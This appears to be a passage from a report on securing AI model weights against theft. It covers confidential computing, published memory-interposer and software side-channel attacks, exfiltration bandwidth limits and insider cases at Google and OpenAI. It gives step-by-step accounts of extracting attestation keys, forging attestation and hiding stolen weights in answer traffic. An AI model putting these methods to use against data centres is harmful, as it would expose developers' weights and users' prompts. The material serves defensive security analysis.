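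In the tests described earlier, confidential mode slowed finished models by as little as 1 to 3 per cent, but it slowed training by 13 to 32 per cent. The technology is therefore currently better suited to data centres that run finished models than to those that train them.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has handled some AI requests from iPhones and Macs since 2024, applies the same principles to prompts. It was built on Apple's own chips:

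1. The phone receives the public keys and attestation reports of several servers.
2. It checks that each server's measurement matches a software release in a public log.
3. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The machines that direct the traffic can't.
4. The server answers the request and deletes it.

Outside researchers can inspect the software in the log, but users still have to trust Apple for the chips and the buildings, since it controls both.

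### Attacks on the memory modules

In 2025, researchers broke these protections with small circuit boards called interposers, which fit between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Cost of the device | Memory type | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Read and write access to SGX memory; AMD's SEV-SNP also affected |
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX attestation keys |
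| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside AMD virtual machines |

**Battering RAM** changes the address signals while the server is running, so that two addresses lead to the same memory cells. The attacker can then reach protected data through the second address. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, warned that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

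WireTap is a passive attack that exploits the way current server processors encrypt memory. Their encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker can compile a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them when they recur. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, put the cost of the devices used in these two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

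TEE.fail brought the same idea to DDR5, the memory in the newest servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. An earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. They extracted an Intel key in these steps:

1. They put the interposer under one memory module and changed the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through that module.
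2. They requested an attestation report. To sign it, Intel's software picks a secret random number k and processes it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it fetches one entry from a table of values that it has calculated in advance. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries.
3. They recorded the encrypted form of every entry as the software filled the table.
4. Each later fetch matched one of the recorded entries and so revealed one group of bits. With four-bit groups, 64 fetches reveal a 256-bit k.
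5. They used k and the finished signature to calculate the private key.

In the last step, the attacker uses simple algebra to calculate the private key from k and one signature. A signature on a message hash z consists of two numbers, r and s, that satisfy s × k = z + r × d, where d is the private key. If z = 4, r = 3, s = 5 and k = 5, then d = (5 × 5 − 4) ÷ 3 = 7. Real signatures use 256-bit numbers and remainders, but the calculation is the same.

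Chuang and colleagues could use the extracted key to sign reports that showed a machine with no protection as fully up to date. They also passed NVIDIA's check with a genuine GPU report from a different computer, because nothing tied the report to the machine presenting it. In the one-terabyte example, the key service would then release the data key to an ordinary server controlled by the thief.

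TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, but the hardware part is quick. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of it as a three-minute attack.

The manufacturers don't plan to fix the problem in existing chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out countermeasures because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) recommended an integrity-checking mode on newer processors that provides some protection against Battering RAM. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did not encrypt memory deterministically. Intel switched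 to deterministic encryption on its servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

### Attacks that need only software

Later attacks don't require anyone to touch the server. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, recovered users' prompts from virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX, using only the software that a cloud operator controls. Before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or word fragment in a large table. The hypervisor can't read the table in the protected memory, but it can find out which parts the tokenizer visits:

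1. It temporarily blocks access to the virtual machine's memory pages, which are typically 4 kilobytes each.
2. When the tokenizer needs a page, the processor stops and notifies the hypervisor.
3. The hypervisor unblocks the page, then tests which 64-byte pieces of it have entered the processor's cache.

The layout of the table is public, so the sequence of visits reveals the words. NVIDIA's protection doesn't prevent this, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything. Intel excludes this kind of leak from TDX's guarantees. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer that produces the same pattern of visits for every word, and report that the slowdown is acceptable. They warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which they say publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI services.

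This method suits prompts better than weights, because a standard model reads its weights in an order that doesn't depend on their values. But weights can leak in other ways. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory.

Shen and Qin attacked AMD's root of trust on Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, by extracting the secret seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. They needed full control of the server's software and firmware, but SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control. A flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 let them run their own code on the security processor. They then found that the fuses holding the seed were protected against reading but not writing, and used this to recover it. With the seed, they could forge attestation reports for any firmware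 version.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on the older flaw. That does little to help anyone who relies on these processors, because the faulty start-up code is permanently built into them. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a developer can protect itself by configuring its key service to reject that generation.

The December 2026 discovery may weaken attestation too. Intel's attestation reports use elliptic-curve signatures on P-256, one of the curves outside experts suspect are affected, while AMD's use the larger P-384. If the discovery leads to a practical attack on P-256, someone could forge Intel's reports without an interposer.

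### When the data centre's operator is the suspect

Suppose B belongs to a cloud provider that the developer doesn't fully trust. The protection depends on what the attacker can reach.

| Attacker in B | Ordinary server | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder who controls the hypervisor | Can read the weights | Can't, unless the chip or its firmware has a flaw |
| Technician who can also open the server | Can read the weights | Can extract keys with a cheap device |
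| Intruder inside the approved program | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |

The operator is in the strongest position to attack a machine, because it controls the host software and the building. Chuang and colleagues point out that the chipmakers rely on the operator for physical security, while many customers buy confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator. The technology can protect customers from hackers and from most of an honest operator's staff, but not from an operator that is willing to tamper with its own servers.

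An attacker with no access to data centre B can also forge attestation if the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor. The attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and pose as B. The developer can prevent this by accepting only a list of processors that it knows to be in B. The attacker would then have to attack one of those machines, inside a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues report that some TDX users have begun to check processors' locations or keep such lists.

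AI companies depend heavily on rented computers, so the question has become contentious. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing provider, and that Anthropic's are probably not safe from corporate spies at the companies that host them. Anthropic says it requires partners to match its own security controls, including separate systems, audit logs and protection against insiders. The interposer attacks support the general argument because they show that the hardware can't make up for a dishonest host. They don't show whether a spy at a particular provider could get past the guards, cameras and other staff.

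In principle, computing on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the operator or the chip to keep the data secret. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it could process a prompt it can't read. But this is slow. THOR, a system published in 2024, took about ten minutes on one GPU to run BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, on a text of 128 tokens. Without encryption, the same GPU would need about 10 milliseconds or less, so the slowdown is at least 60,000-fold. Researchers have since developed faster methods, but the model in the one-terabyte example has about 9,000 times as many weights as BERT-base. Most such systems also encrypt only the prompt, and encrypting the weights too would make them slower.

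### Limiting how fast data can leave

A developer can also assume that an intruder will eventually reach the weights, and try to make them hard to get out. In 2025 Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. The company expects to lower the limits until even a thief with extensive control of its systems would find it very difficult to copy a model before someone notices. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to find out which data leaves those systems and why, which made unusual traffic easier to detect. The protections are designed mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and are not meant to stop state hackers who target the company specifically.

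Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind the limits, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 turned some stricter security goals into recommendations for the whole industry but didn't lower any existing protection. The limits are therefore presumably still in place, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the actual rates. It removes sensitive details from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid helping attackers.

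At 1 megabit per second, sending the one-terabyte file would take about 93 days. A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Rounding each of the example model's 8-bit weights to 4 bits halves the file and usually does little damage to the model. Rounding to 1 bit cuts the file to 125 GB, but a model that wasn't trained for this may lose much of its ability.

| Outgoing rate | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight | 1 bit per weight |
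|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 10 Mb/s | 9 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 185 Mb/s | 12 hours | 6 hours | 1.5 hours |

The last row shows how legitimate traffic makes it hard to limit outgoing data. If a service sends a billion answers a day of 500 tokens each, at about 4 bytes per token, the text alone is 2 terabytes a day, or 185 Mb/s on average. A limit of 1 Mb/s would shut the service down, but one high enough to let all the answers through would also let an attacker send out the whole model in half a day.

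Using the entire allowance would interrupt the service, so a careful thief would take only a small part of it. At 1 per cent of the answer traffic, the thief would get 20 GB a day and need 50 days for the full file, or about six days for the 1-bit version. The thief could hide the stolen data in what looks like ordinary answers, which would make it hard to detect.

Developers can make the theft take longer. If the service compresses its answers tenfold before they leave the protected area, developers can cap the connection at 18.5 Mb/s, and a thief who took over all of it would need five days to copy the full file. Separate limits for each server help more. If 1,000 servers share the original 185 Mb/s equally, an intruder who controls one of them has at most 0.185 Mb/s and would need about 500 days.

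A's limit on outgoing data needs an exception for the planned transfer to B, which the developer can restrict to the scheduled 20 seconds and to B's address. B then needs its own limit on outgoing data, since A's limit has no effect on an intruder in B.

A thief can also get around the limit by combining two attacks. An eavesdropper records the encrypted terabyte as it crosses the link from A to B, and an intruder in B steals the keys. The intruder then only has to send out the keys, and at 1 Mb/s a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a millisecond.

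## What can be done about insiders with legitimate access?

An insider can steal model weights without breaking into data centre B or decrypting anything. Suppose an engineer whose job includes starting transfers of model weights logs in with a valid password, selects the one-terabyte file and enters the address of a rented server, C, instead of B. The key service checks that the engineer has permission and releases the key. A and C complete a post-quantum key exchange, A confirms that C's certificate is valid, and AES protects the file until it reaches the thief's server.

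Protection against insiders depends on limiting who has access and how much one person can do alone, because encryption and authentication are designed to let authorized users in. These limits also slow down an outsider who has stolen an employee's credentials.

### What insiders have taken

| Case | What leaked or was at risk | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Model weights | The weights appeared online |
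| Mistral, 2024 | Model weights | The weights appeared online |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Chip and software designs | An outside tip |
| xAI, 2025 | Confidential files, according to xAI | A review of security logs |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Conversations | The company found a hidden recorder |

The known leaks of weights seem to have come from people outside the developer who had permission to use the model. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online soon afterwards. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early-access customer. Neither leak appears to have led to a criminal case.

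Legal disputes between AI companies have mostly concerned documents and code. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before he left for a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was trying to get xAI's secrets by hiring its staff, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to revise it.

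### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He worked on software that helps chips train AI models efficiently, so he had permission to read confidential designs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). In May 2022, as a Chinese start-up was recruiting him, he began to copy them:

1. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop.
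2. He converted the notes into PDF files.
3. He uploaded the files to his personal Google Drive account.

The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, puts the total at more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages. Pasting the text into Notes removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software used to recognise confidential files. At 100 kilobytes per page, the collection would be 1.4 gigabytes, about one seven-hundredth the size of the example set of weights, so a limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him down.

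Google noticed a different batch of 66 files in early December 2023. An investigator phoned Ding, and closed the case after he said he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. Ding had taken the call in China while his intern scanned his badge at a Google building in California. Google had a system for spotting employees whose badge and computer were in different places, but it didn't flag him.

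Later that month, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his older activity and found the uploads, 19 months after the first one. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The stolen secrets covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They did not include model weights.

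The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

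Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also fined him $2,500, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), or $25,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

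It is unclear how much the theft helped anyone. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to others, or even opened them after uploading them. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the files. Ding did at least use his access to pitch investors, telling them he could copy and improve Google's platform.

### The recorder at OpenAI

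On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera, so the company installed one, which the FBI says filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, checking behind the television. Other cameras had shown him near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use it. He had also asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms and calendars. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

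The defendant in the OpenAI meeting-room eavesdropping case pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

A judge first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, then ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said (AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the investigation isn't over (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

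A microphone in a meeting room can record employees discussing a training method before anyone sends it over a network. Guards at the front door let employees in, so a company also needs to control access to individual rooms and search those rooms for listening devices.

### Fewer people, and two for each transfer

The simplest control is to let fewer people read the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing them in a given year. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 per cent. With 50, it is about 5 per cent. The 0.1 per cent is an illustration, but whatever the true figure is, the risk falls when fewer people have access.

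Two-person approval means that nobody can move the weights alone. For the transfer from A to B, it could work like this:

1. An engineer requests the transfer, naming the file, the destination and the time.
2. A colleague from another team checks the request against the planned schedule and signs it with a personal hardware key.
3. The key service checks that two different people have signed, and releases the file's key only to B.
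4. The service records the request in a log that neither person can edit.

The engineer who wanted to send the weights to C would now have to deceive or recruit a colleague, which may be easier than it sounds. Ding's intern scanned Ding's badge for him without knowing why he was in China, and told the court that employees often did this for each other. A colleague who approves dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them.

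The rule also has to cover changes to the program that loads the weights. An engineer who can change that program could add a few lines that copy the weights to another machine without any transfer request, so a second person needs to review each change before the program runs.

### Splitting a key among three people

A developer can split a key so that no single person has it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In a two-of-three scheme, any two of three people can rebuild the key.

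The method works because two points determine a straight line, but one point does not. Suppose the key is 42. To keep the numbers small, we use only remainders after division by the prime number 97.

1. The developer picks a random number, say 30, as the slope of the line 42 + 30x.
2. It calculates the line's value at x = 1, 2 and 3. The results are 72, 102 and 132, which leave remainders of 72, 5 and 35.
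3. It gives the first share to Ana, the second to Ben and the third to Carla, then deletes the key and the slope.

Ana and Ben can rebuild the key together. They subtract Ana's share from Ben's, 5 − 72 = −67, and add 97 to get the slope, 30. The key is the value at x = 0, so they subtract the slope from Ana's share: 72 − 30 = 42.

Ana and Carla can do the same. Their shares differ by 35 − 72 = −37, which becomes 60. The shares are two steps apart on the line, so the slope is half of 60, or 30, and the key is again 42.

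Ana can't find the key alone. Her share of 72 fits a key of 42 with a slope of 30, but also a key of 43 with a slope of 29, and so on for all 97 possible keys. No amount of computing can narrow them down. For a real 256-bit key, the developer would use a prime slightly larger than 2^256, and each share would be about 32 bytes. A scheme that needs three people uses a parabola instead of a line.

If each of the three people has a 0.1 per cent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are dishonest is about three in a million. If each held the whole key, the chance that at least one was dishonest would be about 0.3 per cent, a thousand times as high. These figures assume that people act independently, but Ana could persuade Ben to join a theft, or a foreign intelligence service could bribe both.

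Splitting the key also stops helping once two people have rebuilt it. If they do this on an ordinary computer, anyone who controls that computer can copy the key and then use it without the others. Rebuilding the key inside a hardware security module avoids this, but the module still has to release the file's key to a server that runs the model, and an administrator of that server may be able to copy the decrypted weights.

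Splitting a key among three people, so that any two can rebuild it, suits a master key or a backup that staff rarely need. It suits daily operation less well, because a server that restarts overnight can't wait for two people to supply their shares. If two of the three lose their shares, the developer loses the key.

### Using the weights without copying them

RAND points out that most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights directly. A tester needs to see the model's answers, and an engineer adapting it needs to submit training data and start a training job. A restricted interface offers only these operations. The weights stay on a guarded server, and the user gets back an answer or a test score.

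The developer has to choose the permitted operations carefully, because some can reveal the weights. Suppose an interface lets researchers choose the inputs to one layer and read its exact outputs. If the layer multiplies two inputs by the weights 3 and 1 and adds the results, the inputs 1 and 0 give 3, and the inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so two queries reveal both weights. In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, 10,000 queries would reveal all 100 million weights.

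Rounding outputs and limiting the number of queries make this harder, but they also hinder researchers who study how models work. Research that runs new code directly on the weights is even harder to do through such an interface. For that work, a developer can use a smaller model whose theft would matter less, or let the code run only on machines that can't send data out.

An interface doesn't stop someone from misusing the model through its permitted functions. It also doesn't protect the methods that produced the model, because an engineer who never sees the weights may still know how to train a better set.

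### Logs and false alarms

Ding's uploads were in Google's logs all along. According to The Wire China, each day one Google system recorded about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity, and another recorded 6 million uploads and downloads. If each of Ding's 1,200 documents counted as one upload, they made up about one in 1.8 million of the uploads and downloads recorded over the year.

Insider theft is rare, so most alerts about it will be false. If a system wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of 6 million daily events, investigators get 600 false alarms a day. A company can reduce this number by combining signals. Many uploads to a personal account, a login from China and a badge scan in California on the same day would be far more suspicious together than any one of them alone.

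Logs of access to weights are easier to monitor because they should have far fewer entries. If the developer expects three transfers this month, a fourth is worth checking. However, a log helps only if someone follows up on what it shows. Google caught Ding's December uploads, but the investigator relied on his signed statement and did not discover the much larger collection from the previous year.

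### Vetting

Vetting can include checks on criminal records, finances, outside jobs and foreign contacts. A check at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding. He had worked for two established American chip companies, and his messages with a Chinese recruiter began more than a year after he joined Google. Repeated checks might have found his second job. He never told Google about it, but his name appeared in pitches to investors.

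Honest employees may also leak information by accidentally revealing too much at a conference or over dinner. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human weaknesses highly exploitable by every class of attacker, including amateurs. Vetting won't predict accidental disclosures, but training can make them less common.

### What RAND asks for

At the third of its five security levels, RAND introduces restricted interfaces to the weights and calls for fewer people to have access. To protect algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information their work requires. They make this stricter at each level from the second upwards.

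| Level for insights | Measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic good practice, with the first compartments at level 2 |
| 3 | Formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme, separate network zones |
| 4 and 5 | Government-standard vetting, isolated facilities, limits on researchers' travel and communication |

They think leading developers could start on the first three levels now. The top two might need government help, since a private company can't run a security clearance system by itself.

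### What companies have done, and their critics

Google already had many of these controls when Ding worked there. The US Department of Justice lists badge readers, activity logs, extra access limits for sensitive files and automatic restrictions on employees travelling to China. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific". Google's security staff said at the trial that they had to search an enormous volume of data and that Ding's method of copying had hidden the usual warning signs. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why the badge trick worked.

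Anthropic said in 2025 that it requires two people to authorise access to its weights. Shortly before the announcement, it revised its safety policy so that the security standard it was adopting no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for them.

OpenAI said in 2024 that access to sensitive resources could require approval from several people and expire after a set time. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had also restricted which staff could discuss new projects, added fingerprint checks to some rooms and moved some technology to isolated computers.

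Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that he had warned the board that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him that April, and he said the warning was part of the reason. The company denied this and said it disagreed with many of his claims.

Outsiders can't settle most of these disputes, because companies disclose which controls they have but rarely how often those controls fail or how many people are exempt. An independent test could provide better evidence, for example by having a trusted employee try to send a harmless file labelled as model weights to an unapproved address.

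### The costs

**Slower research.** If 200 researchers each lose half an hour a day waiting for approvals, the company loses 100 working hours a day, about what 12 full-time employees work. Compartmentalizing information may do more damage than these delays, because researchers can't build on results they don't know about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and research speed to be worse for insights than for weights, because protecting insights affects conversations and documents throughout the company.

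Close monitoring can also damage trust. Employees who think any message may be used against them are less likely to admit mistakes that the security team needs to hear about quickly, such as leaving a checkpoint on a laptop.

An AI company that screens staff by nationality could repeat the mistake of the China Initiative, a US government programme against economic espionage that led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin before it ended in 2022. If the company employs 1,000 people from one country and one of them is a spy, treating them all as suspects wrongs 999 people. It also does nothing about a spy from another country or a local employee with debts. Checks based on a person's access and behaviour are fairer and probably more useful, although government-standard vetting could still exclude many foreign researchers.

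**Whistleblowers.** Tools that catch thieves can also identify employees who report dangers to a regulator. California has protected staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks since January 2026, and US law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. These protections are weaker if a manager can see in the logs who opened a safety report the day before a complaint. A company can reduce the problem by offering a reporting channel that its security team can't monitor, and by requiring approval from outside an employee's management before anyone searches that employee's records.

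Strict limits on access to the weights do little harm to whistleblowers, since nobody needs a copy of a model to report that it is dangerous. They also affect fewer people's daily work than limits on information. A developer can therefore reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its insights, an option Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly allow for. It can then restrict information most tightly for the few methods that would help a rival most.
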